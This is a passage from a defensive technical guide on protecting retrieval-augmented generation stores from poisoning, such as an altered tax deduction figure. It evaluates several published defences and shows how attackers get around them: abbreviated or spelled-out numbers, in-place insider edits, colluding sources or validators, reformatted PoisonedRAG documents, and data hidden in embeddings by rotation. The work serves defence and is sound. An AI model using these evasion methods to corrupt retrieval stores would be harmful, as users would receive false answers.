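Many proposed defences compare embeddings instead of words, assuming that a false passage's embedding will be at an unusual distance from those of genuine passages. This works badly for altered numbers. In a second version of RAGShield, Patil made 174 numerical edits and compared each passage's embedding before and after, using one embedding model. The average cosine similarity was 0.9989, a change of only 0.0011, and an alarm set to go off at a change of 0.05 caught none of the edits.

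A more sensitive alarm would also be triggered by harmless changes. Losing a heading or moving a chunk boundary affects many words, so it will often shift the embedding further than changing one digit does. An operator who kept the original embedding for comparison could have kept a hash of the text instead.

Patil also offers a proof that numerical edits must have a small effect, but it assumes that an edit changes only the representations of the edited tokens. To see what this assumption does, take an embedding that averages one vector per token:

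e = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

If every vector has length 1 and an edit changes *m* of the *n* vectors, the average moves by at most 2*m*/*n*. For two tokens in a passage of 200, the limit is 0.02.

The assumption holds for older models that give each word a fixed vector. In the encoders now common in retrieval systems, each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, so changing one digit can change all 200 vectors. If each moved by 0.1 in the same direction, the average would move by 0.1, five times the supposed limit. The proof therefore doesn't cover these encoders, and the case against embedding alarms depends on the measurements.

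Those come from one model, but Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) offer independent evidence from 13 models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. They wrote 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers might say that an investor owns 20% or 5%. They checked which answer's embedding was closer to the question's. On average, the correct answer's was closer 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

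The models did best with numbers such as 0.5, scoring 62%, and did no better than chance with four-digit numbers. Qwen3-Embedding-8B, one of the strongest models tested, scored only 53.3% on numbers with a comma, like those in the tax passage. MiniLM-L6, the model in RAGShield's first version, scored 50.7%.

This test measures whether an embedding helps find the right number, which is slightly different from how far an edit moves the embedding. An edit could clearly change a model's embeddings even if they don't help identify which answer fits the question. But the results make it unlikely that Patil picked an unusually poor model.

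RAGShield's first version makes a doubtful claim about small edits. Its abstract credits the contradiction detector with catching a change from $15,000 to $15,500, and a later passage says that even this change moves an embedding away from the consensus. The detector meant to notice that movement flags a document when its similarity to the average embedding for its topic is below 0.70, an angle of more than about 45.6°. The same paper's in-place edits had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, an angle of only 4.9°. An edit of that size could trigger the alarm only if the original was already more than 40.7° from the average.

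The first version may well have caught the false documents it tested, because they arrived as new documents and probably differed from the stored ones in more than just a number. Given the second version's findings, it is unlikely that the change from $15,000 to $15,500 led to their detection.

### A registry of numerical claims

The second version of RAGShield compares the numbers directly. It builds a claim registry, a list of what each source states about each quantity, and checks retrieved passages against it:

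1. When a document enters the store, a program finds the numbers in it with hand-written patterns.
2. The program links each number to a subject that the document names before or after it, such as the standard deduction for a single filer.
3. It saves the claim in the registry with its source.
4. When the retriever returns a passage, the program extracts the passage's claims in the same way and compares them with the registry.
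5. If a claim looks disputed or suspicious, the program replaces the passage with the most trusted one that contains the agreed value.

A separate tracker holds a calendar of expected updates. The IRS, for example, usually announces new amounts in October or November, so a change in March would produce an alert for someone to review.

The registry needs little computing time or storage. Patil estimates that it takes about 12 minutes to process 100,000 documents, uses 5 megabytes to store the resulting 50,000 or so claims, and adds 8 milliseconds per question.

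For the main test, Patil used 2,742 passages of real tax guidance and generated 430 attacks by altering their figures. The registry caught all 430. Patil also rebuilt several embedding-based defences from their published descriptions, and 82% of the attacks on this material got past them.

The perfect score warrants some caution because all 430 attacks came from 86 claims that appear in at least two sources, so the correct figure was always available elsewhere. If the tax page is the only document in the store that gives the deduction, the registry has nothing to compare it with, and the test doesn't show what would happen.

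False alarms are also a concern. Patil tested for them only on passages without such claims, where there was little to flag. The extractor's precision was 83.3%, so about one in six of the claims it extracted was wrong, and such an error can make a genuine passage look suspicious. False alarms could be quite common on passages full of tax figures. The calendar was tested even less, on eight cases.

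An attacker who knows the patterns can write around them. Patil tried seven ways of doing this in 139 tests, and 43 succeeded, or 30.9%. That average is misleading, because four of the methods never worked and the other three always did:

- writing the number in words
- giving it as a percentage of another amount, such as "103.3%" of last year's
- abbreviating it, as in "$15.5K"

An attacker would use one of the three. Formatting can also cause trouble without an attacker. In a test of eight questions with TinyLlama, a very small language model, poisoned passages produced eight wrong answers without the registry and one with it. The remaining error was on the Medicare premium question, where the program treated $185.00 and $185 as different amounts.

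Patil suggests replacing the patterns with a trained language model that extracts the claims. For a passage with an approved copy, a word-level comparison is simpler, and it shows that "$15,000" has become "$15.5K" even if no program can parse the new text. The registry is more useful for passages without an approved copy and for finding other documents that mention a disputed figure.

The registry also depends on most sources being right. Patil tested this by putting false values into it before the attack. With three correct sources, it detected 83.3% of altered claims, well below the perfect score in the main test. With two of the three sources poisoned, it detected 87.5%, and with all three poisoned, 45.8%. The 87.5% result is probably not reassuring, because the remaining correct source still causes a disagreement that triggers the alarm, but the program would then replace the passage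 with one containing the majority's false value.

A language model could also compare the two passages. Patil argues against this partly because models make errors on 10–30% of simple numerical comparisons, a figure that is unlikely to hold for the strongest models of late 2026. Patil's more lasting objection is that an attacker can write that the amount is "updated" to reflect a new adjustment. A model may accept that explanation, whereas a program that compares only the numbers ignores it. A language model can still help a reviewer by summarising a long list of differences, as long as it cannot clear the passage.

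### A lawful change in the middle of the year

The real standard deduction for 2025 is neither $15,000 nor $15,500, which complicates the tax example. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) published its amounts for the 2025 tax year on October 22, 2024, in a release it now labels as historical (IRS, 2024). *IRS releases several inflation figures for 2025 tax year*, a summary of that announcement, gives $15,000 for a single filer.

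Congress then passed a new act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025. It raised the deduction for that same tax year to $15,750, the amount now given in the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill provisions*. Axios' *IRS releases new tax brackets, increases tax deductions* (2025) lists both the old and new amounts, including an increase from $30,000 to $31,500 for married couples filing jointly. IRS (2025) published the 2026 amounts on October 9, in its usual autumn announcement.

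A calendar that lists only October and November for changes would flag the new figure in July. That is acceptable if the alert goes to a person who looks up the law, as Patil proposes. It would be harmful if a program treated every unexpected change as an attack and restored the $15,000 figure.

The hash check also can't detect text that has become wrong without changing. A passage approved in November 2024 still matched its hash after July 4, 2025, although its figure was by then wrong. An expiry date at the end of the tax year would have come almost six months too late.

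Counting sources wouldn't have helped at first either. On the day of the change, every older document in the store still gave $15,000, so a registry that accepted the majority figure would have rejected the first page with the correct amount. The operator needs a way for one recent, authoritative source to override many old ones, and someone should approve that exception, because an insider could also use it to get a false amount accepted.

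RAGShield's own tests show how easily this goes wrong. Both versions list $15,000 as the correct deduction, though the law had already changed when Patil published them in 2026. The second version also treats $18,000 as the correct gift tax exclusion and $19,000 as the poisoned value, but $19,000 was the official amount for 2025. The tests are still evidence that the program can spot a changed number, but if someone loaded their answers into a live registry, the program would change a true statement about 2025 into a false one.

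A registry should therefore store the period each amount applies to. "Standard deduction, single filer, tax year 2025" and the same entry for 2026 can then have different values without conflicting. Each entry also needs the date the source published the amount, because $15,000 and $15,750 were both official figures for 2025.

Watching the original page may not reveal such a change. The IRS kept its October 2024 release online and added a notice at the top warning that it may not reflect current law. A program that compares only the passage containing the figure will find no difference on the live page. The operator should compare the whole page and watch for new laws and announcements on the subject.

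After the operator approves the new amount, the old passage may still be worth keeping, since someone may ask what the IRS originally announced. But it needs a version label that the retriever uses. *VersionRAG* (2025) describes a system that organises documents by version and filters out those that don't fit the question. In its developers' tests, the system answered all the version-specific questions correctly, while ordinary retrieval answered 55% correctly because it mixed similar text from several versions. A perfect score on the developers' own questions is weak evidence about other collections, but the failure of ordinary retrieval is plausible because embeddings change little when a number changes.

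### Passages that have no record

An old store may contain many passages that nobody hashed at review. Tran and colleagues survey detectors that look for signs of poisoning in the text or in the model's behaviour, and so need no record:

- Some measure perplexity, which is high when a language model finds the wording surprising.
- Some compare the retrieved passages and flag any that disagree with the rest.
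- Some look for words that make a passage seem artificially relevant to a question.
- Some measure how much attention the model pays to each passage while it writes the answer.
- Some monitor the model's internal activity for patterns associated with poisoned text.

Most of these suit passages that an attacker has added to the store. They are less likely to detect an in-place edit to the tax page. "$15,500" is no more surprising than "$15,000", and the rest of the passage is genuine, so it contains no text planted to make the retriever select it. If the page is the only source for the deduction, no other passage will contradict it, and the model will rightly give it a lot of attention.

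Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alerts when altered passages are rare. Suppose 100 passages in a store of 1,000,000 have changed, and a detector flags 95% of altered passages and 1% of intact ones. It would correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 9,999. Fewer than one in 100 of the 10,094 alerts would be real, and reading them all at two minutes each would take about 336 hours.

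Lowering the false alarm rate to one in 10,000 would reduce false alerts to about 100, so roughly half of all alerts would be real. Confirming a rate that low takes a large test. RAGShield's first version had no false alarms in 200 queries, but with so small a sample, the true rate could still be as high as 1.9%, or 19,000 false alerts across a million passages. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer would need to test about 30,000 intact passages without a false alarm.

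Running the detector on a smaller, more suspicious group of passages is usually easier than improving it. If the access log shows that a stolen account wrote to 2,000 passages, including all 100 altered ones, the original detector would produce 95 real alerts and 19 false ones. A reviewer could read all 114 in an afternoon.

### Statistical checks on embeddings

Similar detectors exist for embeddings that have no signed hash. Wanger tested two standard ones while studying how an insider might smuggle documents out of a company by hiding data in its embeddings. Each detector learned what 27 clean embeddings looked like, then scored 41 others before and after alteration. Wanger measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random altered embedding as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

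Both detectors scored 1.0 when Wanger shifted every embedding by the same amount or added a lot of random noise. With the lightest noise they scored 0.64 and 0.80. With small rotations, which turn an embedding slightly without changing its length, both scored 0.50, no better than chance. They also did no better than chance on these rotations in two larger collections totaling more than 26,000 passages, so the small training set doesn't explain the failure.

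Larger rotations were easier to detect because they push embeddings away from the region where real text normally falls. A small rotation leaves an embedding within that region, so a detector trained only on normal embeddings has no basis for flagging it. When Wanger hid 256 bytes in each embedding by rotation, one detector scored 0.92, and at 512 bytes it scored 1.0. In a larger collection, with 6,705 clean embeddings for training, the same detector scored at least 0.83 with only 64 bytes hidden.

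Wanger concludes that such detectors are useful as a first filter but that an operator shouldn't rely on them to show that embeddings are intact. For instance, the detectors could catch a faulty conversion that shifts a whole batch.

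## Turn the checks into a trust score

By now the operator may know whether a passage matches its record, what kind of difference caused any mismatch, who supplied the text and how often that supplier is right. A program has to use this information each time someone asks a question, so most designs combine it into a trust score, usually a number between 0 and 1.

### Keep three fields before forming the number

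Integrity status, origin and source reliability should stay in separate fields, because different events change them. Integrity status changes as soon as someone edits the stored text, and changes back when the approved copy is restored. The recorded origin depends on evidence such as a signature, which is no longer reliable if someone steals the key. Source reliability is based on a track record and changes slowly.

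Suppose an operator scores each field from 0 to 1 and keeps only the average. The tax passage with the altered figure might get 0 for integrity, 1 for origin and 0.8 for reliability. An unaltered post from a little-known blog might get 1, 0.5 and 0.3. Both average 0.6, but the tax passage needs its approved text restored, while the blog post needs to be replaced with a better source. The operator can't tell from the average which fix a document needs.

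A single number also makes a source's track record less accurate. If the altered passage leads to a wrong answer and a user complains, the program will lower the tax agency's reliability rating, even though the agency published the right figure. After enough complaints, the program will trust the agency's other passages less too. With separate fields, the operator can update a source's reliability using only passages whose hashes matched.

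### Fixed tiers with caps

The simplest way to get a number is to look it up. RAGShield assigns each source to one of five tiers, then limits the score according to how well the operator can prove the text's origin:

trust = min(tier, cap)

The cap is 0.5 if the operator has only confirmed the web address over an encrypted connection, 0.6 if it also saved a hash on arrival, 0.8 if several official sources agree, and 1.0 for a full signed record. The table shows the resulting scores.

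| Source tier | Address only | Hash saved | Official sources agree | Signed record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, US Code (1.0) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Agency publications (0.8) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Audit reports, memos between agencies (0.6) | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Public comments, freedom of information responses (0.3) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unsigned or old material (0.1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

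Better evidence raises the score of a tax agency's page from 0.5 to 0.8 but doesn't change the score of a public comment. This makes sense because proving who wrote a comment doesn't make it more accurate.

The tiers rank sources by authority. Patil offers no data showing that agency publications are right 80% of the time, so an operator shouldn't read 0.8 as a probability. Some placements are also debatable. For example, a freedom of information response gets the same 0.3 as a comment from a stranger, even though it may contain an agency's own records.

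RAGShield's tests provide almost no evidence about the tiers. The prototype implemented only the top tier, with a simulated signature, and the three lower tiers existed only as a design. Patil also varied how strongly the trust score affected ranking. The attacks failed at every setting, even when ranking ignored trust, so other parts of RAGShield must have stopped them.

An insider can exploit the tiers by editing a passage in place, since the passage keeps its tier. An outsider can try to get a false claim quoted in a document from a higher tier. For example, Federal Register notices often summarise public comments. If the splitter separates a commenter's claim from the words "one commenter stated", a claim that would score 0.3 in the original comment scores 1.0.

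### Reliability from agreement between sources

Tiers need someone to judge each source in advance. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, propose RA-RAG, which estimates reliability from how often sources agree, without an answer key. The program collects each source's answers to a set of questions and then, in outline, repeats two steps:

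1. For each question, take a vote among the sources and accept the answer with the most weight behind it. All sources have equal weight at first.
2. Set each source's reliability to the share of its answers that match the accepted ones, and give reliable sources more weight in the next vote.

The program stops when the numbers stop changing much. The method works well if sources make mistakes independently, because two careless sources will then rarely give the same wrong answer.

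Websites often copy from each other, though, and an attacker can run several sites. Suppose three sites under one owner always agree, and two honest sites disagree with them on four of ten questions. The three sites win every vote, so the program rates them 100% reliable and the honest sites 60%. It then gives the three sites even more weight in the next round.

An attacker can also be honest almost all the time. A site that gives 199 right answers and one false tax figure is 99.5% reliable by this measure, so the false figure is trusted as much as the right answers. Estimating reliability separately for each topic would help a little, but a site could still be accurate on every tax question except one.

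Hwang and colleagues tested RA-RAG with simulated sources of differing reliability and with real ones. With simulated sources, they could check whether the program recovers reliabilities they already know, but the results are weaker evidence about sites that copy or coordinate. They also acknowledge that someone can hack a reliable source. The same problem arises when someone edits a passage in the store, because the passage keeps its source's good record even though the source didn't write the edited text.

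### Reliability from users' feedback

Another approach is to ask users whether the answers were right. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, start every source at 10 points and update its score *R* after each answer:

- *R* becomes *R* + *f*(*d*) if the answer was right
- *R* becomes *R* − *f*(*d*) if it was wrong

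Here *f*(*d*) estimates how much document *d* contributed to the answer. One way to measure this is to leave out sentences and see how much the answer changes. If the model appears not to have used the retrieved documents, the program leaves *R* unchanged and lowers a separate usefulness score.

Lu and colleagues tested this with six sources containing the same Wikipedia documents. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the correct answer words in each source with random ones. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered 30.6% of questions correctly when the system treated all the sources alike. After 500 questions of feedback, it answered 42.7% or 49.9%, depending on how the system measured *f*(*d*). A conventional system scored 44.2% with entirely clean sources, which should be the upper limit. Since 49.9% is higher, the systems must have differed in more than the quality of their sources.

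When each source had different documents, the accuracy gains shrank to only one to three points across two models, because the program favoured the cleanest source even when the relevant document was elsewhere. Real archives are more like this second test, since even a very reliable tax agency is no help with a question about storm warnings.

The scores are on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together so that none can rewrite it alone. The ledger links each update to a query, but it can't show that the user's rating was honest. A company could ask questions that its own site answers well and approve every answer. At the October 2025 prices that Lu and colleagues used, updating one source cost 2.6 cents, so 1,000 such ratings would cost about $26. The score also has no upper limit, so a source with thousands of points can keep a high score despite many later complaints.

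### Trust spread over a graph of documents

Users will only ever rate a small share of a large store. Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, extend those ratings to other documents by linking documents that are related. Their system, TrustPropRAG, adds a supporting link when two documents come from the same source or back each other up, and a conflicting link when they contradict each other. A language model trained to compare sentences finds the support and contradictions. The program then chooses a trust score τ between 0 and 1 for every document so that this total is as small as possible:

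L = Σ *w*(τᵢ − τⱼ)² over supporting links + Σ *w*(τᵢ + τⱼ − 1)² over conflicting links + λ Σ(τᵢ − *y*ᵢ)² over rated documents

The weight *w* is the confidence in a link, *y* is close to 1 for a good rating and close to 0 for a bad one, and λ sets how much ratings count. The first sum pulls supporting documents towards the same score. The second pushes the scores of conflicting documents to add up to 1, so a higher score for one means a lower score for the other.

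Without ratings, the program can't determine which side of a conflict is right. If passage A gives $15,000 and passage B gives $15,500, scores of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B satisfy the conflicting link exactly as well as the reverse. If a user confirms A, the best solution is 1 for A and 0 for B.

An in-place edit can exploit the supporting links. Suppose A is from an independent tax guide, B is the agency's altered passage, and C is another of the agency's passages, which is intact. Users have confirmed A and C. With every weight and λ set to 1, and good ratings worth 1, the lowest total comes from these scores:

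| Passage | With a same-source link between B and C | Without that link |
|---|---|---|
| A, tax guide, $15,000 | 0.75 | 1 |
| B, altered agency passage, $15,500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C, intact agency passage | 0.75 | 1 |

The altered passage gains trust from its source, and both genuine passages lose some. The operator can prevent this by checking hashes first and removing the same-source links from any passage whose hash doesn't match.

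Li and Chen used 300 questions from each of three datasets, which had 805 to 1,037 documents each. Half the questions had false documents made by the PoisonedRAG method, and 30% of all documents had simulated ratings. The trust scores raised the share of factual documents among the five retrieved from 38–57% to 77–96%.

They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets.

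| Version | Correct answers | Factual documents retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 31% | 51% |
| Ratings used but not spread | 36% | 62% |
| Spread through support and conflict only | 44% | 79% |
| Spread through same-source links too | 49% | 92% |

The last row is probably too optimistic. These two datasets don't identify sources, so Li and Chen invented source groups and put factual and false documents in separate ones. Every same-source link therefore joined two factual documents or two false ones. A store with an in-place edit breaks that pattern, because the agency's altered passage and its genuine ones have the same source. The 44% result is a better guide because it doesn't use the invented groups.

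In another comparison, 28% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were correct without trust scores. Using the scores only to rank documents raised this to 41%, and also showing them to the model raised it to 46%. Showing scores to the model before the program had optimised them gave 27%, so the benefit came from the estimates and not just from mentioning trust.

Accuracy still improved when 40% of the ratings were wrong, and rating 10% of the documents gave most of the benefit. But those errors were random, whereas an attacker would aim false ratings at the documents that link to many others.

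Building the largest graph took 18 minutes for 1,037 documents because the program compared every pair. At the same time per pair, a million documents would take about 32 years, so a large store would have to compare only documents on similar topics.

*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) starts from a fixed reliability score for each source and can add a similar spreading step. Its test used ten questions, 110 clean documents and ten adversarial ones. The average reliability score of the retrieved documents rose from 0.737 to 0.863 even without spreading. This is weak evidence, because a program that ranks by a score will retrieve documents with higher scores whether or not those scores are right.

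### Scores from a committee

Experts can also score the documents themselves. Liu, Che and Li (2026), in *TrustRAG*, describe a system in which registered experts, called validators, rate each document before anyone uses it. (An earlier defence with the same name works differently, by grouping retrieved passages with similar embeddings.) The document's score is

*w* = *S* / (*n* × *S*max)

where *S* is the sum of the ratings, *n* is the number of validators and *S*max is the highest rating allowed, which is 10 in the prototype. If 20 validators give a total of 160 points, the score is 160/200, or 0.8. As the formula stands, a validator who doesn't vote has the same effect as one who gives zero.

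Validators keep their ratings secret so that nobody can bribe or punish them. Each submits a zero-knowledge proof that they are registered, haven't already voted on the document and have chosen a rating in the allowed range. Four computers add the ratings without seeing any of them, and a blockchain stores the result and a hash of the document.

These measures protect how validators' judgments are counted, but Liu and colleagues say the system cannot prevent poor judgment or large-scale collusion. They warn that a high score means the validators approved the document, not that it is true.

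A minority of validators can move an average a long way. If all 20 validators give a false document 2 out of 10, its score is 0.20. If seven of them collude and give it 10, the score rises to 0.48. A median would stay at 0.20, but it is harder to compute while the ratings are secret. Secrecy also prevents the operator from noticing that the same few validators always give 10.

Liu and colleagues measured only the overhead of the cryptography and didn't test whether the scores improve answers. Creating a proof took between 0.9 and 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods, and counting up to 100 votes took about 1.1 seconds. These times are short enough because both steps happen before anyone asks a question.

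The saved document hash ties the committee's approval to one exact text. The published retrieval steps check the scores and the ranking but don't list a separate check of each retrieved text against its registered hash. An operator should add one, because an altered passage could otherwise receive the score that the committee gave to the original.

### What an additive score lets through

Once the operator has numbers for the separate fields, it is tempting to add them up with different weights. Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, do this in one of their system's three stages:

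trust = 0.45 × provenance + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

Provenance is 1.0 for a source on an approved list, 0.5 for an unknown source and 0.1 for one labelled untrusted. Consistency is the share of a passage's words that also appear in the other retrieved passages, and relevance is the retriever's score. The program drops any passage with a trust score below 0.35.

A passage with an approved label scores at least 0.45, even if its consistency and relevance are both zero. Mohanty and colleagues present this as a guarantee that the program will never drop a correctly labelled clean passage. But an in-place edit doesn't change the label, so the program will never drop the altered tax passage either.

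In practice the altered passage would score much higher than 0.45. Suppose the original has a consistency of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.9, for a trust score of 0.91. Changing one word in a 200-word passage lowers its consistency by at most 1/200, which takes less than 0.002 off the trust score. A correct passage from an unknown source with the same consistency and relevance would score only 0.685. Mohanty and colleagues say they didn't design the system to catch numbers that someone changes after a document enters the store.

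A passage labelled as untrusted can still be kept. With a consistency of 0.6 and a relevance of 0.5, it scores 0.355. That consistency is plausible, because clean passages in the tests had average consistencies between 0.52 and 0.66.

At first, the full system reduced the success rate of the PoisonedRAG attack from 79% to 1% on a store of 2.68 million passages. Mohanty and colleagues then changed only the formatting of the false documents, and all 500 they tested got past the first stage. On Natural Questions, the attack now succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 56% against a system with no defence. It succeeded even though the false documents in all these tests carried a label identifying them as poisoned, which no attacker would provide.

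One reason is that false passages written to support the same claim use many of the same words. On Natural Questions, they were more consistent than the clean passages once they made up more than 21% of the retrieved passages, so two false passages out of five were enough. The limit was 25% on HotpotQA and 56% on MS MARCO, two other question sets. Mohanty and colleagues tried but failed to predict these limits from how similar the passages were, so an operator has to measure the limit for its own store.

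### Let a failed check set the limit

Adding a fourth term for integrity wouldn't solve the problem. For a failed check to bring an otherwise perfect passage below 0.35, integrity would need more than 65% of the total weight. Any intact passage would then score above 0.65 from integrity alone, even a false one from an unknown source.

The alternative is to let the weakest field set the score:

trust = min(integrity, origin, reliability)

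The table applies both rules to the marks used earlier, with an intact copy of the tax passage for comparison.

| Passage | Integrity | Origin | Reliability | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact tax passage | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| Altered tax passage | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Intact blog post | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Under the minimum rule, a good label can't offset the altered passage's failed check. The operator can set the integrity mark to 0 to remove such passages, or to a low value such as 0.2 to cap their score but keep them for a reviewer to consult.

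Under this rule, a single bad mark can greatly lower a passage's trust score. If the program estimates a source's reliability from only five questions, two unlucky answers can lower the score of every passage from that source. The operator should use a default value, such as the source's tier, until the program has enough evidence for an estimate.

### When most mismatches are harmless

The best argument against removing every mismatched passage is that most mismatches come from routine maintenance, so the rule would discard a lot of correct text to stop a few false figures.

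Some assumed numbers show the size of the problem. Suppose 5% of mismatches are tampering, and a passage is correct 95% of the time if its mismatch is harmless but 10% of the time if someone has tampered with it. The chance that a mismatched passage is correct is then:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.9075

About 91% of mismatched passages are correct, nearly the same share as for harmless ones. Removing all mismatched passages would lose almost ten correct passages for each wrong one removed.

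However, this figure describes the passages in the store, and users only see the ones that the system retrieves. An attacker will alter a passage that many people ask about, such as the standard deduction. If the system retrieves tampered passages ten times as often as the others, the chance becomes:

(0.95 × 0.95 + 10 × 0.05 × 0.10) / (0.95 + 10 × 0.05) = 0.9525 / 1.45 ≈ 0.66

A retrieved passage with a mismatch is now wrong about a third of the time. The factor of ten is also an assumption, but even if the system retrieves tampered passages only four times as often, the chance that a mismatched passage is correct falls to about 80%.

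Suppose the system first sorts the mismatches with simple tests, such as comparing the texts without extra spaces, and these clear 90% of the harmless mismatches and none of the tampered ones. About 66% of the passages still unexplained are then correct in the store. If the system also retrieves the tampered ones ten times as often, only about 24% of the unexplained passages that reach the model are correct.

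The argument against removal therefore holds for mismatches in general, but not for those that remain unexplained. A passage whose mismatch has been cleared as harmless should keep its full score. If the mismatch is unexplained, the passage's score should be capped at a low value. If a number, name, date or negation has changed, the passage should not be used. In the last two cases, the model can read the saved approved copy instead.

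Every input here is a guess until the operator has looked at some real mismatches. Reading a random sample of 200 would give a rough estimate of the share caused by tampering. The retrieval logs would show whether those passages come up more often than others.

### Missing records and expired reviews

A passage with no record has neither passed nor failed a check. RAGShield gives unsigned and old material a score of 0.1. In a store that predates the records, every passage would score 0.1, whether it came from the tax code or a public comment. It would be more useful to keep each source's tier and cap these passages at 0.5 until someone reviews them.

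That leniency would let an insider avoid a failed check by deleting an altered passage's record, so the program should look for the passage in the signed list of the store's contents. If the list shows that the passage once had a record, the program should treat the missing record as a failed check. The 0.5 cap applies only to passages that the operator has listed as never having had a record.

When a review has expired but the stored text still matches its hash, the program should keep the integrity status as "matched" and lower the score through a separate limit for the age of the review. Otherwise, staff will look for tampering in a passage that only needs another review.

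Lowering the score a little each month suits subjects that change gradually, such as advice about software, but tax amounts change on particular dates. If the score of the $15,000 passage had fallen gradually from 0.8 to 0.7 over the summer of 2025, it would have been misleading both before and after the change in July. The limit should also depend on the question, because an expired passage about last year's deduction is still a good source for someone completing last year's return.

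### Summaries of several passages

RAGShield has a rule for any combination of texts, which an operator can also apply to stored summaries:

trust(combination) ≤ the lowest trust score among its parts

If a summary draws on passages with scores of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3, its score can be at most 0.3. The average would be 0.63, which is too high because the summary's only tax figure might come from the passage that scored 0.3. Averaging gets worse as the group grows, since adding one passage that scored 0.3 to 19 that scored 0.8 lowers the average only to 0.775.

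The drawback is that large summaries will usually have low scores. If 5% of passages have low trust and the system picks passages independently, a summary of 20 passages has a 64% chance of including at least one with low trust. In a system like RAPTOR, which summarises its own summaries, one low-trust passage can limit the score of every summary built on it. The operator can avoid this by removing low-trust passages before the model writes the summary.

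The lowest score among the parts is an upper limit on the summary's score. A model can misread a table or drop the exception for dependants even when every source passage is sound, so a summary that nobody has reviewed should score lower than its sources.

The summary's record should also list the hashes of the passages it was based on. If a reviewer later finds that one of those passages contained the altered $15,500, the summary's own hash will still match because the summary hasn't changed. The operator can use the listed hashes to find and rewrite every summary that used the passage.

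## Use the score to rank passages and instruct the model

Before the model writes an answer, the operator can use the trust score to filter low-trust passages out of the search, move them down the list after the search, and label each passage in the prompt with how far the model should rely on it.

### Filter before the search

A database filter can limit the search to passages at or above a minimum trust score. In RAGShield, Patil proposes minimums of 0.8 for legal and medical questions, 0.6 for financial questions and 0.3 for questions about procedure. The model can then use a public comment with a score of 0.3 to help explain how to file a form, but not to state a tax amount.

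The minimums have to be scores that passages can reach. In RAGShield, a passage backed only by a saved hash can score at most 0.6, however authoritative its source. An operator with saved hashes but no signed records, and no second official source to confirm the text, could not use any passage to answer a legal question, even one from the US Code. The standard deduction is both a legal and a financial subject, so whether this operator's system answers a question about it could depend on how a program classifies the question.

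Filtering out low-scoring passages before the search works better than deleting them from the results. If the retriever returns five passages and three fall below the minimum score, deleting those three leaves the model with only two, even when the store contains others that meet the minimum. Filtering first also protects against flooding. An attacker who adds 100 public comments about the standard deduction can fill the results of an ordinary search, but not those of a search that skips public comments.

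The filter uses a score saved before the question arrived, so it misses any edit made since. If an insider changed $15,000 to $15,500 after last night's sweep, the saved score is still 0.8 and the passage gets through. The hash check at retrieval will catch the edit, but it runs only after the search has found the passage, so the operator also needs a step after the search.

A strict minimum also treats scores of 0.59 and 0.61 very differently, although no trust score is that precise. The filter is best kept for passages the operator has a definite reason to exclude, such as those with an unauthorised change to a number, with ranking used for smaller differences in trust.

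### Rank again after the search

RAGShield ranks passages with this formula:

score = similarity × trust^α

The operator chooses α, which sets how much trust affects the ranking. When α is 0, trust has no effect, and larger values push low-trust passages further down.

Suppose someone asks about the standard deduction and the search finds three passages. A is a reviewed passage about the deduction from the tax agency. B is closer to the wording of the question, but it has an unexplained mismatch, so the operator has capped its trust at a fairly lenient 0.5. C is a reviewed agency passage about filing deadlines.

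| Passage | Similarity | Trust | Score at α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reviewed | 0.78 | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.624 | 0.50 |
| B, mismatched | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| C, off-topic | 0.55 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

B leads when α is 0. A overtakes it once A's advantage in trust outweighs B's advantage in similarity:

(0.8 / 0.5)^α > 0.86 / 0.78

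Taking logarithms gives α > ln(1.103) / ln(1.6), or about 0.21. The same calculation for C gives 0.95. Between these values, the order is A, B, C, as the operator wants. At α = 1, C ranks above B, so a system with room for two passages would give the model a page about deadlines and leave out one about the deduction.

The loss may not matter here, because B's text is in doubt anyway. But old passages that never had a record are also capped at 0.5, and many of them are correct. Ranking one of those below an off-topic passage wastes a place in the prompt.

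No single α avoids this for every question. If the operator lowers B's cap to 0.2, the useful range of α shrinks to 0.07–0.32, and an α of 0.5, which worked before, now ranks C above B. Setting a minimum similarity is more dependable. If the program first drops every passage with a similarity below 0.6, C is removed and α only determines the order of A and B.

There is a reasonable case for α = 1. If similarity were the chance that a passage is relevant and trust were the chance that it is correct, and the two were independent, their product would be the chance that it is both. Neither number is a probability, though, so an operator should try several values of α on questions with known answers.

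The formula also works only when similarity is positive. Some re-rankers return negative scores, and multiplying a negative score by a low trust score brings it closer to zero, which moves the passage up the list. The operator has to convert such scores to a positive scale before applying the formula.

### How many passages to rank

Ranking can only promote passages that the search has found. If the search returns five passages and the prompt has room for five, a new ranking changes their order but not which ones the model reads. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* therefore describes fetching three times as many passages as the prompt needs, or 15 if it has room for five.

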